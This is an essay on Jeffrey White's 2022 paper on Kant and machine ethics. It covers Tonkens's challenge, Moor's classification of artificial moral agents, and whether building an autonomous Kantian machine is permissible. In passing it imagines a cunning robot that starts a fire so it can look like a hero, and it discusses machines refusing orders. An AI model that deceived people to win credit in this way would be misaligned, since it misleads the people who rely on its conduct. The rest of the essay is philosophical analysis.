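# Jeffrey White's "Autonomous Reboot" Paper on Kant, the Categorical Imperative and Machine Ethics

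## What challenge does the paper answer, and how does it continue the Aristotle paper?

In "Autonomous Reboot: Kant, the categorical imperative, and contemporary challenges for machine ethicists" (2022), Jeffrey White argues that an engineer who builds a machine autonomous in Immanuel Kant's sense does not violate the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. He also argues that machine ethics must aim to build such a machine. White, a philosopher, has worked with the cognitive neurorobotics group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan since 2017.

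The article answers the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who argued in "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009) that building a Kantian machine would itself go against Kant's ethics. It is the second of two paired papers. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists both in the same issue of the journal *AI & Society*, with "Autonomous reboot: Aristotle, autonomy and the ends of machine ethics" (the Aristotle paper) on pages 647–659 and the article on Kant (the Kant paper) on pages 661–673.

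White had worked on this material for well over a decade. His 2006 doctoral dissertation was on conscience, and in a short 2008 paper he called it a mistake to reduce the categorical imperative to the demands of rationality. In the subtitle of his 2012 article "Autonomy Rebuilt", he promised a comprehensive account of autonomous moral agency. He treated Aristotle and Kant together in *Autonomous Reboot*, a long unpublished draft from about 2014. In 2017 he spoke on the prospects for "fully autonomous (Kantian) AMAs" at the University of Agder in Norway and at Tilburg in the Netherlands, and gave a seminar in Okinawa under nearly the same title. The two articles carry identifiers from 2020, so he had probably finished them well before the 2022 issue, where a reply by the philosopher Charles Lassiter follows them.

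The published abstracts confirm the thesis and what each of the two papers covers. White's discussion of Moor, Tonkens, Beavers and Wallach, and his steps from Aristotle to Kant, come from the 2014 draft, and the published articles may word them differently.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines that act ethically and whether machines can be moral agents at all. People in the field call a machine that makes moral decisions an artificial moral agent, or AMA. The term covers anything from a program that applies principles somebody else gave it to a being that is responsible for what it does. The philosopher James Moor divided this range into four kinds in 2006 and 2007, and both Tonkens and White use his classification.

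An *ethical impact agent* is any object whose actions have ethical consequences. Moor's example is the robot jockeys of Qatar, which freed human jockeys from servitude. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral significance by design. Examples include cockpit instruments that warn pilots of unsafe conditions, and spam bots. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies what matters morally in a situation and acts on suitable principles supplied from outside. A nursing robot that weighed a patient's refusal of medicine against the harm of a missed dose would be one. Moor regarded this kind as the paradigm case for robot ethics because it is philosophically interesting but still simple enough to build. A *full ethical agent* is what we ordinarily take an adult human being to be, rational and free. Moor did not expect robots to reach this level, and White remarks that human beings seldom do either.

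The classification is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025) asks how well it serves regulators under the European Union's AI Act. The step from explicit to full agent is central to the disagreement between White and Tonkens. Tonkens thinks machine ethicists are seeking explicit agents, whereas White wants full agents.

White also thinks Moor's scheme is incomplete. It classifies agents by what they are, but other agents have to recognise this, and may not be able to do so from behaviour alone. He gives the example of Western colonial powers, which treated indigenous peoples as lacking a moral standing that they had all along. He therefore adds a three-level scheme from Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2004), which he values because it considers how we ascribe agency. At the lowest level, a machine performs some function without direct human help. At the middle level, it pursues open-ended tasks without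 step-by-step instructions. At the highest level, which White equates with Moor's full agent, it sets its own goals and reflects on its own intentions.

### Kant's moral law and the lying promise

Kant was an obvious choice for anyone who wanted to build ethics into a machine, because his central principle looks like a test one can run on rules. In spring 2009, Philosophy Now published *Machine Morality*, a set of articles that included a piece by Thomas Powers on how a computer might process Kant's categorical imperative.

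The test applies to a *maxim*, the principle on which an agent acts, which states what the agent does and for what end. Kant's best-known example, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a man who needs to borrow money. He knows that he cannot repay it, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is roughly "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I never will."

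The *universal law formula* of the categorical imperative requires an agent to act only on maxims that it could will as a law for everyone. So the borrower has to imagine a world in which everybody in need makes false promises to repay. No lender in that world would believe him, so he couldn't get money by promising. His plan needs a working practice of promising, which couldn't exist if his maxim were a law for everyone. Kant's objection is that the borrower can't will the maxim and its universal version together. This objection doesn't depend on consequences, since one more liar may do no damage to credit at all.

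The *humanity formula* forbids an agent to treat rational beings, including itself, merely as means and not also as ends. The word "merely" is important here, and will be again for the question of whether engineers wrong the machines they build. An honest borrower and a lender use each other as means, one to get money and the other to earn interest, but each knows what the other is doing and can agree to it. A lender cannot agree to a lying borrower's plan, because it works only as long as the lender does not know about it.

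Both formulas are *categorical*, meaning they bind every rational being, whatever it wants. "Keep your promises if you want to borrow again" is only advice, because a man who will never need another loan can ignore it.

Suppose the borrower tells the truth because he fears the courts or values his good name. Something other than his own reason then determines what he wills, which Kant calls *heteronomy*. If he instead tells the truth because he sees that he could not will the lie as a law, he obeys a law that his own reason gives him, which Kant calls *autonomy*. This is much narrower than the everyday idea of autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes personal autonomy as the capacity to decide for oneself and pursue a course of action, often regardless of its moral content, so a borrower who lies can also be autonomous in this sense.

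Engineers use "autonomous" even more loosely. White quotes Michael Arbib, who in 2005 described an autonomous machine as one with considerable control over its sensory inputs and an adaptive set of criteria for choosing actions, but reserved for humans the dignity of finding their own path in life. An engineer would call a mine-clearing robot out of radio contact autonomous, but in Kant's terms it is completely heteronomous. White complains that machine ethicists have often worked with two classes of autonomy, one for people and one for their tools, and so have not had to ask whether a machine could have the kind people have.

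The last Kantian idea White needs is the *kingdom of ends*, an ideal community of rational beings in which each is both author and subject of the common laws. The lying borrower wants a law that binds everybody except him, because his lie depends on other people's honesty. Nobody has that exemption in a kingdom of ends. No such kingdom exists, but Kant calls it an idea that our conduct can help to realise. White relies heavily on this ideal because it gives a moral agent a goal as well as a test.

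### Tonkens's dilemma

White presents the challenge as a dilemma. Machine ethicists either succeed or fail in making truly moral machines by following Kant, and "in either case, we fail."

The first possibility is that they fail. The machines would then be incapable of autonomy and always need human direction. They would be tools, and would raise only the familiar ethical problems of tools. White thinks this outcome is more likely in practice, but he doesn't discuss it further because it doesn't affect whether it is permissible to build a Kantian machine.

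If they instead succeed, they will have built a Kantian AMA, a machine that is rational and free in Kant's sense and acts from duty. Tonkens argues from both formulas above that building it violates the categorical imperative and is therefore wrong. He also holds that its makers would have made something they did not want, because treating the machine as an end in itself would require people to respect it as an equal member of the moral community, with rights and standing like those of human beings. He assumes that machine ethicists do not want this and puts the burden of argument on anyone who would grant such rights, a burden White accepts.

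Freedom also makes the successful machine unwelcome because an agent that is free in Kant's sense can act wrongly. On Tonkens's account, machine ethicists want "an ethical robot, not one who sometimes acts ethically", but a robot kept perfectly ethical by programmed rules has no free will. White grants him this. A machine therefore cannot be both Kantian and perfectly reliable.

The dilemma is weaker than it sounds. The first branch is a failure only for someone who wanted a full ethical agent, not for anyone content with Moor's explicit agent. Even if machine ethicists do not want to give robots rights, that has no bearing on what they owe to a robot once it exists. The dilemma therefore depends mostly on the charge that creating the machine is wrong in itself.

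White also words the challenge more strictly than Tonkens did. Tonkens asked for an ethical framework that engineers can implement and that permits them to build the machine in the first place. He examined Kant's as a leading candidate, found that it fails the second condition, and advised machine ethicists to look elsewhere. Someone who accepted all of this could still try Aristotle or Mill. White turns the challenge into a demand for a single comprehensive framework in which machines are rational and free, as Kant requires, and also perfectly ethical, as machine ethicists supposedly require, so replacing Kant with another theory no longer meets it. He takes his reason for insisting on this from two other writers.

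### Beavers's fear and Wallach's request

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, Anthony Beavers observes that people now do, but that "thinking" has lost some of its older meaning. His phone may be smart, but he doesn't consider it thoughtful or wise, qualities for which a computational notion of thinking has little use. By 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser had raised the possibility of a Moral Turing Test, which would judge machines on their morals much as Turing's test judges them on their conversation. Beavers fears that "moral" will lose part of its meaning in the same way "thinking" did.

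Beavers calls the end result "ethical nihilism". As White explains it, conscience, duty and free will drop out of the description of an agent, leaving only its place in a chain of causes. Beavers considers keeping them in the description the "hard problem" of machine ethics, and he suggests rearranging the landscape of traditional moral concepts until engineering solutions come into view. White adopts the metaphor and calls his own method "landscaping".

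White gives two reasons for thinking the problem urgent. First, if nobody can say what a full moral agent is well enough to build one, there is a gap in our explanation of morality and a worse one in our justification of it. If the gap is permanent, as some philosophers believe the gap in our understanding of consciousness is, people may stop trying to close it and eventually forget why they wanted to. Second, in practice, ethical claims become hard to defend without an adequate theory, and the moral experts are simply whoever holds the best positions.

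The first of these reasons proves less than White wants it to. We cannot build a full moral agent at present, but ornithologists in 1850 still had a subject to study even though nobody could build a bird. Still, the reason shows why he objects to machine ethicists dropping Kant for another theory. He thinks that whatever they leave out of the machine they will eventually leave out of their picture of people.

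Wendell Wallach is more hopeful. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* he described computers as a new testbed for theories of ethics and decision-making. He also asked for more than the existing theories offer, under the heading of a comprehensive approach. White draws mainly on a 2010 article, in which Wallach complains that ethicists look for separate moral faculties that an engineer could install one by one, such as a "moral governor" that polices a robot's actions. Wallach argues that a moral agent works as an "integrated being", whose moral acumen comes from many cognitive mechanisms at once. Their results either merge into a "composite feeling" or conflict, and a conflict is a signal to stop and reflect.

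White calls this a decidedly Kantian picture. That is surprising, since Kant firmly held that feeling cannot be the ground of moral judgement, and by his definition a will that simply followed its composite feeling would be heteronomous. The picture resembles Kant's in the reflection that a conflict sets off, but in little else. Still, Wallach gives White a positive goal to put beside Beavers's warning, which is a single account of moral agency that covers both natural and artificial agents. White takes the first of three courses that the draft lists for machine ethicists, which is to reinterpret traditional ethics until it yields such an account. The other two are to "muddle through" without one or to give up.

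### From the Greek city to the kingdom of ends

White divides this task between the two 2022 papers. The Aristotle paper, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, sets out the challenges from Tonkens, Beavers and Wallach, then explains autonomy in Aristotelian terms. The Kant paper uses that explanation to interpret Kant, and replies to Tonkens.

White begins the Aristotelian part with the origin of the word *autonomous*, which joins the Greek for "self" and "law". The Greeks applied it to cities and states whose members lived by their own customs instead of laws imposed by outsiders, so the "self" was a community. White also traces "person" to *persona*, a character in a play. A character exists only within a drama that others are acting in too, and in this old sense somebody who contributes nothing to the common story has no standing as a person.

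Aristotle calls man the political animal. He says nature has given man a social instinct, a sense of what is just and unjust, and the speech to convey it to others. A political community is an association of beings who have this sense, and its characteristic work is administering justice. Anyone who cannot take part is either a god or an outcast, and the outcast is a "lover of war" and the worst of animals. White concludes that autonomy belonged first to the group, and that an individual shared in it by contributing to justice within the group.

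Kant then moves the law-giving into the individual. White follows the Kant scholar Andrews Reath, who takes Kant's model of the autonomous agent to be the political sovereign, who makes law and answers to no outside authority. Each rational agent becomes such a sovereign over itself. But White says the Kantian agent, like a good king, identifies its interests with those of its kingdom, lives under its own laws and judges its own conduct. It legislates as a member of the kingdom of ends, where it is both ruler and "lowest peasant subject".

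The second paper relies on the first for the idea that the self that legislates already belongs to a community and has a stake in how it goes. Without this Aristotelian idea, Kant's agent can look like a solitary reasoner that checks maxims for consistency, with no evident reason to care about the result. White thinks that Tonkens argues from an "anemic" version of Kant much like this one. In White's version, membership in the community depends on what an agent does for justice, and he can say that nothing so far forbids a machine from taking up the same purpose. He can also explain what is so bad about moral failure. An agent that issues laws for others and exempts itself has put itself outside the community, as Aristotle's outcast is outside the city.

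How much of this comes from Kant is less clear. The history of a word is weak evidence for what a philosopher meant by it two thousand years later. Kant does write of legislation and a kingdom, but he reserves the rank of sovereign for a being that has no needs and whose power is equal to its will. Human beings are members, who make the laws and are also subject to them. A robot that ran on batteries would have needs too, so it could hardly rank higher. White conflates the two positions when he describes the good king as "first member" of the moral community.

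Aristotle and Kant also differ in their order of explanation. For Aristotle the whole comes before the part, so there has to be a city before there can be a citizen. Kant starts with a single rational will and reaches the community by asking what laws such wills could share. White says that Kant "transformed" the older idea, which is fair, but White still needs the community to come first. And the social instinct that holds Aristotle's city together is, for Kant, one more inclination. A borrower who keeps his word out of fellow feeling still has a heteronomous will. In the draft's epigraph, the Kant scholar Allen Wood says that the human race is to refashion itself by *opposing* its "natural-social impulses" where these lead to competition and discord. Because Wood limits this to the quarrelsome impulses, he does not contradict Aristotle outright. But on his reading reason has to build the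 community of ends, partly against our nature, while White wants the legislating self to belong to it from the start.

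## Would building a Kantian machine break the categorical imperative?

Tonkens makes three arguments against the maker of a Kantian machine. White quotes them at length in the 2014 draft and then tries to answer them. The arguments do not depend on whether the community or the individual comes first for Kant.

### Tonkens's three arguments

The most direct argument uses the humanity formula. Tonkens finds that the reasons people give for developing moral machines "are all oriented towards the satisfaction of human ends".

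1. The humanity formula forbids us to treat a rational being merely as a means and not also as an end.
2. A Kantian AMA would be a rational being.
3. People would make Kantian AMAs only for human purposes.
4. Whoever makes a rational being only for somebody else's purposes treats it merely as a means.
5. So whoever makes a Kantian AMA violates the humanity formula.

The conclusion depends on step 4, because we can use something as a means without using it *merely* as a means. White mentions this step only in passing, with the idea that we treat the machines as means "in their very conception".

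Tonkens also appeals to the universal law formula. He thinks it "hypocritical to ask machines to follow rules that do not permit their creation".

1. An agent may act only on a maxim that all moral agents could act on in the same context.
2. The maker builds a machine that is supposed to live by this law.
3. The law forbids building such a machine.
4. So the maker imposes on the machine a law that she breaks in making it.
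5. Nobody can will, as a law for everyone, a maxim that exempts its author from the law she imposes on others.
6. So the maker violates the universal law formula.

Tonkens calls this a "contradiction of volition". But step 3 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If the law permits building the machine, the maker is not a hypocrite for asking the machine to obey it. The charge of hypocrisy therefore needs an independent reason to think the maker does wrong, and so far the only one comes from the humanity formula.

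In the last argument, Tonkens takes the machine's point of view.

1. A Kantian AMA judges by the categorical imperative.
2. The categorical imperative forbids making Kantian AMAs.
3. The wrongness of making the machine carries over to the machine's existence.
4. So a Kantian AMA that reasons correctly will find its own existence morally abhorrent.

Tonkens considers this the worst case. White imagines a machine that wakes every morning disgusted with itself and whose only remedy is to destroy itself. A consistent Kantian machine might not have even that remedy, because Kant argues that suicide to escape a life that promises more suffering than pleasure fails the universal law test.

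### White's appeal to conscience

White concedes that this analysis "appears strong", but thinks it leaves out conscience. In the abstract of his 2008 paper "Good Will and the Conscience in Kant's Ethical Theory", listed on PhilPeople, he writes of "the conscience, and so the categorical imperative", as if what is true of conscience is also true of the imperative. In the draft he calls conscience "arguably the core of Kantian moral theory". He even sees it at work in the lying promise, where he thinks conscience makes the borrower see that his maxim would destroy promising. But his main evidence comes from Kant's later ethical writings.

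1. Every moral being has a conscience, which absolves or condemns it for what it has done and for what it is thinking of doing.
2. Anyone who knows that he has followed his conscience has done all that morality can demand of him.
3. We must do nothing that we know may tempt others into deeds for which their consciences may later condemn them.
4. The only duty left is to cultivate one's conscience and obey it.
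5. A maker can build a Kantian AMA in good conscience and leave it free to exist as an end in itself, with this same duty.
6. So the maker need not violate the categorical imperative, and the machine need not abhor itself.

White calls step 3 the "formula from conscience" and offers it as a further form of the categorical imperative. He concludes cautiously that the violations "seem to be avoided".

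White's formula from conscience looks more like one duty that follows from the categorical imperative than like another version of it. In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker (2022) discuss what appears to be the same passage about temptation, and they read it as part of a wide duty not to interfere with the moral development of other human beings. They also list Kant's three main formulas as universal law, humanity and autonomy, with no formula from conscience.

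White also reads the remark about the only duty too broadly. In the translation he quotes, Kant writes of the only duty "there is here room for", but White drops the "here" when he repeats the phrase. Kant means that nobody can have a duty to acquire a conscience, only to cultivate the one they have. Kant is not reducing the rest of morality to that duty.

The larger problem is that a maker can have a clear conscience and still act on an impermissible maxim. On Benossi and Bernecker's reading, practical reason judges what our duty is, and conscience tells us only whether we have submitted our maxim to that judgment. A maker may do this carefully and still get the wrong answer. Her clear conscience might then protect her from blame, but Tonkens asks whether her maxim is permissible.

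The formula may even count against White. A machine that is free but easy to exploit tempts its owners to exploit it, and they may later have guilty consciences if they do. A maker who foresaw this would have a reason not to build such a machine.

That leaves the second half of step 5, the claim that the maker lets the machine exist as an end in itself. This is a good reply to the humanity argument, and it doesn't require a special theory of conscience.

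White has another reply to the argument from abhorrence. Late in the draft he quotes Kant's remark that every good moral disposition can be grafted on to a man who dreads finding himself contemptible in his own eyes. White infers that a moral machine needs the capacity for self-abhorrence, so we shouldn't try to build one without it. But Kant's man dreads despising himself for what he does, and he can avoid that by behaving well. Tonkens's machine would abhor its own existence, and good behaviour wouldn't change how it was made.

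### Versenyi's argument for building moral robots

The other thing White thinks Tonkens leaves out is an argument by the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi, who in 1974 used the same two formulas and reached the opposite conclusion. As White presents it:

1. A Kantian moral agent is an end in itself, and it is irrelevant whether it has a human body or a machine one.
2. The moral law directs us to pursue moral ends, not specifically human ones.
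3. If we are able to make moral robots, we are able to further moral ends by making them.
4. To leave this ability unused would be to neglect a natural gift, which nobody can will as a universal law of nature, and to neglect humanity in our own person.
5. So if we are able to make moral robots, we ought to.

Part of this bears on Tonkens's claim that people would make such machines only for human purposes. Somebody might build one because she thinks the world would be better with more moral agents in it, and she would then want the machine to exist partly for its own sake. Tonkens may be right about the reasons engineers gave in 2009, but that does not show that nobody could have a better reason.

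### Two makers

An example of neither Tonkens's nor White's making helps separate what each gets right. A hospital is short of night nurses, and two engineers, Anna and Bruno, each build a machine to do the job. Both machines are rational and free in Kant's sense. Anna's machine can form its own purposes, but she threatens to erase it whenever it refuses an order or asks to do something else. Bruno tells his machine why he built it and asks whether it will take the job. It may say no, or take the job and leave later.

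Anna has to use threats because her machine can refuse. A machine that couldn't refuse wouldn't be free in Kant's sense and would simply be a tool. Obedience itself isn't the problem. White points out that autonomous agents often do as they are told, as members of a team or a family, and that their autonomy lies partly in being able to say no. Bruno's machine might follow the ward sister's orders all night and still be autonomous.

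Anna violates the humanity formula because her machine has ends and she gives them no weight. Its consent doesn't count, because she would erase it if it refused. Tonkens's charge therefore applies to her even if her conscience is clear.

Step 4 of Tonkens's argument is false. If it were true, Bruno would be as guilty as Anna, because he also built his machine for a human purpose. But a couple who have a child because they want somebody to take over the farm do not treat the child merely as a means if they also care what the child wants and let it become a dentist. Similarly, Bruno uses his machine as a means, much as a lender uses an honest borrower, but he also treats it as an end.

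Anna may wrong her machine when she designs it, if her purpose is to threaten it later. Someone might object that the machine doesn't exist yet, so there is nobody to wrong. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, considers a similar puzzle about children. On Monday a sadistic doctor injects Jane, who is unconscious, with a drug that will cause her great pain when she wakes on Tuesday. He wrongs her, although she can't feel pain when he gives the injection. The comparison isn't perfect, because Jane already exists on Monday. Even if it holds, it doesn't show that Bruno does wrong, because he doesn't plan to threaten his machine.

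A defender of Tonkens could find better support in what Kant wrote about parents. Heiko Puls argues in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) that Kant bases the duty to make one's child happy on a kind of guilt. Parents bring a person into existence on their own initiative and so create her need for happiness, for which they owe her compensation. Puls thinks this implies an ethical case against having children at all, but that Kant's teleology, his account of purposes in nature, removes it. That account might excuse parents but not engineers. Still, Bruno can accept that engineers would owe something to a machine they made without accepting that they are forbidden to make it.

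The universal law formula leads to the same verdicts. Anna's maxim is roughly "When I need work done, I will create a being that can choose its own ends, and force it to serve mine." She can imagine a world in which everyone acts on this, but she can't consistently will it. Her parents created her, so in that world they would have decided what she works on, and she needs her own freedom to carry out her plan. Restricting the maxim to machines would be arbitrary if Versenyi is right that the body is irrelevant. Tonkens's complaint that the maker adopts a maxim she "excludes herself from being accountable to" fits Anna well, and in her case it no longer assumes what it is meant to prove.

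Bruno's maxim is "When I could use a rational being's help, I may create one, and I will leave it free to choose its own ends." His parents could have acted on this maxim when they had him, and he can accept other people acting on it. He is not a hypocrite, because the law he expects his machine to obey permits what he did.

So Bruno's machine has nothing to abhor. Anna's machine can correctly conclude that she wronged it, but not that it should not exist, because the categorical imperative tests maxims and the machine had no maxim before it existed. Similarly, a child whose parents wanted only a farmhand can condemn them without condemning itself. Tonkens disagrees, holding that the moral standing of the human action is "in some sense projected onto the very existence of the machine".

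White is therefore right that an engineer can build a Kantian machine without violating the categorical imperative. But his reply applies only to makers like Bruno, and there may be few of them. Benossi and Bernecker observe that robots become less useful as they approach personhood, because it is immoral to exploit persons. Hospitals, for example, already employ nurses who can resign, so a machine that could also resign would lose one of its attractions.

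### From "permitted" to "necessary"

In the draft, White sets out to show that we are "categorically required" to create fully autonomous machines, not merely permitted to. The Kant paper calls a Kantian AMA a necessary goal for machine ethics research. The draft's clearest argument for a requirement is Versenyi's appeal to natural gifts, which isn't strong enough to establish one.

Kant discusses a man who has a useful talent but prefers to enjoy himself. The man can conceive of a world in which everyone neglects their talents, but as a rational being he cannot will it. Benossi and Bernecker explain that Kant derives narrow, perfect duties from maxims that we cannot conceive as universal laws, and wide, imperfect duties from maxims that we can conceive as universal laws but cannot will. The duty to develop one's talents is a wide one. It forbids a person to neglect them altogether, but leaves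 her considerable freedom to choose which to develop and how far. An engineer who could build a moral robot but spends her career on water pumps has not violated this duty.

Versenyi's argument also assumes that building the robot is permissible. Someone with a natural gift for forgery has no duty to make a career of it. So White can't use the argument to show that building a Kantian machine is permissible. If it is permissible on other grounds, Versenyi gives us a reason to think it admirable.

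Benossi and Bernecker argue that we may even prevent robots from becoming moral agents. They think we can both imagine and will a world in which everybody does this, whereas preventing a human being from becoming a moral agent would show disrespect for rational nature. They argue this partly because they think robots can't become moral agents in Kant's sense, a claim White would reject. But they also consider Kantians who extend moral consideration more widely, such as Allen Wood, who thinks animals deserve it because they have preferences and act on them, and so have part of what reason requires. Benossi and Bernecker deny that robots have even this part. Even if some existing robots do have preferences, a machine that nobody has built has none, and it is hard to see how it could have a claim to be built.

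Beavers, like Tonkens, thinks that a genuine moral robot must be able to act wrongly. He concludes in *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* that we cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, only to simulate moral behaviour. As a prohibition this seems too strong, since every child can grow up to do wrong and we don't think it immoral to want children. But an engineer, unlike a parent, can choose to make something that merely simulates goodness, and the risk of wrongdoing is a respectable reason to do so.

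Formosa and Ryan conclude in *Making Moral Machines* that, all things considered, we have strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. That is a sensible way to defend a project. But it is a much weaker claim than White's, because other considerations can outweigh strong reasons, though not a categorical requirement.

White may be using "necessary" in a narrower sense, to mean that machine ethics has to aim at a full moral agent if it is to be a branch of ethics, as medicine has to aim at health. I think this claim is more plausible, but it would bind people only while they wanted to practise machine ethics. Kant would call it a hypothetical imperative, like the advice to keep your promises if you want to borrow again.

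### What people would owe the machine

If somebody does build a Kantian machine, Tonkens would by default refuse it the rights of equals. White answers that we must grant those rights to "the right kinds of" machines. He quotes Kant's statement that autonomy is the ground of the dignity of humanity and of "every other intelligent nature". White says that demanding anything further, such as a natural birth, "is beginning to look like prejudice".

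Kant supports White on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* says Kant thought that each person's self-governing reason was decisive grounds for regarding everyone as having equal worth and deserving equal respect. Kant does say that we have direct duties only to human beings. But Benossi and Bernecker explain that his reason is that only humans both take part in moral legislation and can be met in experience. God fails the second condition. Bruno's machine would meet both, since it is rational by hypothesis and anyone on the ward can see it.

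Tonkens's default makes sense for machines whose autonomy is in doubt, including any that an engineer might present in the near future, but it makes less sense for a machine that is a Kantian agent by definition. His humanity argument assumes that the machine is an end in itself, so he can't rely on that status to condemn its maker and then treat it as unproven when considering whether the machine has rights.

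Giving robots rights could limit how we use them. Benossi and Bernecker doubt that robots will ever qualify, but agree that if they did, they would have the same rights as us, or at least a right to their "life". They would also have duties to themselves, so we could not make them sacrifice themselves to save people in an emergency, which is one of the things people most want robots to do.

White weakens his position when he describes how a machine gets its dignity. He says that an agent "earns its stake" in the moral community through its actions, and that we may grant machines "the luxury of dignity" when all indications show that they are making the world better. But a passage White quotes makes clear that, for Kant, humanity has dignity because it is *capable* of morality. The lying borrower has behaved badly, but his lender still may not enslave him. If a machine had to earn its dignity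 by good conduct, Anna could withhold it as long as she found the conduct unsatisfactory.

Bruno owes his machine more than freedom. If Puls is right about why parents have duties to their children, a maker is also responsible for the needs he creates. Bruno's machine needs electricity, repairs and spare parts, and if it can get them only from him, it is not really free to refuse the job.

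## Why does White think that following rules is not enough?

Tonkens thinks machine ethicists want a robot whose programmed rules fix everything it does, so that it cannot act unethically. He describes their goal as reducing a robot's morality to "something like unchallengeable inclination". White replies that a field with this goal might as well be called the "Ethics of Hammers".

White's answer depends on Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. Kant's example in the *Groundwork* is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. If he does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business, his conduct accords with duty but has no moral worth, and he might cheat the child if it wouldn't hurt his business. He acts from duty only if he charges the fair price because he sees that it is right.

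A self-service till whose software cannot overcharge is in one respect better than the shopkeeper, because changes in the market won't affect its honesty. But if the programmer had entered a rule that added ten per cent for children, the till would have applied that rule just as consistently. It is reliable only in following its program, and somebody else has to make sure that the program is right. White therefore does not regard a rule-bound machine as a moral agent, and compares its conduct to habit or compulsion.

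A till doesn't need to be a moral agent, but White objects to people who would call such a machine ethical and make it the aim of machine ethics. He criticises Arkin and Powers in the part of the 2014 draft that sets out Tonkens's challenge. Of the two published papers, the Aristotle paper sets out that challenge, so these criticisms are more likely to be there, although neither abstract names Arkin or Powers.

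### Governors, right acts and muddling through

White takes the phrase "moral governor" from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who works on military robots. It refers to a pre-programmed system that guides what such a robot does. White finds the phrase contradictory in Kantian terms, because an agent governed in this way is not autonomous and so is not a moral agent.

This is a weak criticism of the device itself. A speed limiter prevents speeding even though it doesn't make a lorry law-abiding, and Arkin could rename his governor without changing how it works. The criticism is stronger against the idea that adding more and better governors will eventually produce a moral agent. Hooker and Kim (2019) argue similarly in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that people fear autonomous machines because they think of autonomy as freedom from external constraints, including ethical ones, whereas in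 deontological ethics (the duty-based tradition to which Kant belongs) ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy. A governor is an external constraint, so adding one to a robot does not bring it closer to having principles of its own.

White also objects to the purpose of military robots, which is to keep soldiers out of harm's way and spare them the trauma of war. He calls this "Killing without consequences." Kant, by contrast, hoped for perpetual peace, and advised people to seek out the poor and the imprisoned in order to feel for them. But this is an objection to weapons rather than to rules, so it doesn't apply to a rule-bound nursing robot. *Perpetual Peace* even forbids states at war to use assassins, poisoners and other methods that would destroy trust once the fighting ends, and a Kantian might well prefer a weapon that could not break that rule.

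In a 2011 article, *Incremental Machine Ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Powers recommends "limited behaviorism". Since nobody has produced a comprehensive theory that works in practice, he suggests looking only at "the equivalence of right acts", whether a person or a machine performs them. On this view, a borrower who repays from duty, a borrower who repays for fear of the courts and a program that transfers the money on the due date have all done the same right act. Kant would agree that all three acts accord with duty. White objects that the approach stops there. Other people supply the machine's rules and judge the results, and good intention is no longer considered, which he sees as a step towards the nihilism that Beavers fears.

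Powers also advises machine ethicists to "muddle through", adapting the ethical frameworks they have as new machines arrive and learning from experience as new parents do. White pursues this analogy "until it breaks". Parents may have to muddle through when a baby is unexpected, but engineers plan their machines. Parents also don't usually raise their children to be "unfeeling killing machines". And parents can be liable for what their children do, so White thinks engineers should be liable for what their machines do.

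None of this shows that we can avoid muddling. People who plan a child carefully still learn most of what they know about parenting after the child is born. White makes a stronger argument in a footnote, where he warns that early technical choices may limit later improvements. Engineers who start without a clear idea of a full moral agent may then be unable to build one in small steps. This may be true of only some technologies, and White doesn't give an example.

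### The cat and the refused order

White imagines a household robot that is sweeping the floor when it discovers that a neighbour's cat is trapped in a burning house. The robot talks to witnesses, contacts the fire department and notes that the fire is some way from the cat. It then reaches through a window, coaxes the cat out and holds it until a suitable person can take over. The cat comes easily because the robot has spent months befriending it without being told to, perhaps by letting it lick egg off the breakfast plates before washing them.

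After hearing the story, an engineer could write the rule "Stop cleaning if an animal is in danger and you can safely help", but the robot would have needed that rule beforehand. More generally, in a passage White quotes, Versenyi argues that a robot with fixed behaviour would need "almost infinite knowledge" of what is good or bad for human beings in any conceivable situation to be perfectly safe, which Versenyi thought impossible even in theory. The egg is even harder to write a rule for, because nobody could see how useful it was until months later.

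This complaint differs from the one about the till. Any list of rules will eventually fail to cover some case, and a longer list only delays this. But even if the list covered every case, the machine would do right only because somebody had told it to. White moves between these complaints without separating them, although a reply to one may not answer the other.

The cat example also causes difficulties for White. He says the rescue suggests moral agency only if the robot acts out of concern for the cat, and he admits that a cunning robot might start a fire to look like a hero. Without a fire, we may see no difference between a moral robot and an ordinary cleaning machine. Powers could say this supports limited behaviorism, since acts are much easier to check than motives.

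Free agents often do as they are told, as Bruno's machine might on the ward, but they can also refuse. White contrasts this with the army, where refusing counts as a malfunction or worse. Commanders there define the mission, as Arkin puts it, "whether it be a human soldier or a robot". Tonkens's ideal killer robot could not hold its fire when given "sound orders". White answers that a truly moral machine, like a truly moral man, would rather disobey a "sound order" than champion injustice. His example of injustice is killing women and children at a wedding party and then killing the people who come to rescue them.

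An order to do that is not sound, however, and Tonkens doesn't say that a robot should obey unsound orders. A robot that only follows rules could also refuse, if its program forbade it to fire on civilians. But the rules themselves can be bad. If the commanders have listed the wedding party as a legitimate target, a robot that only follows the list will fire, whereas a moral agent can ask whether the list is right.

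Kant gives the disobedient soldier only limited support. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) he says that an officer must obey orders while on duty, though the officer may criticise them in public as a scholar. Elsewhere he says that the duty to obey covers only what does not conflict with inner morality. So a Kantian soldier could refuse to take part in the massacre, but could not refuse an order merely because he thought it unwise.

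### The lying promise as a computation

Powers had made a stronger case for rules in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006. The paper starts from the fact that computers can handle the rules that a rule-based ethical theory produces. The universal law formula is especially attractive because it is a procedure for testing maxims, so a machine that could run it would not need an engineer to list every duty in advance. According to the opening of the 2011 reprint, the machine needs only "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and a great many human beings may do no better.

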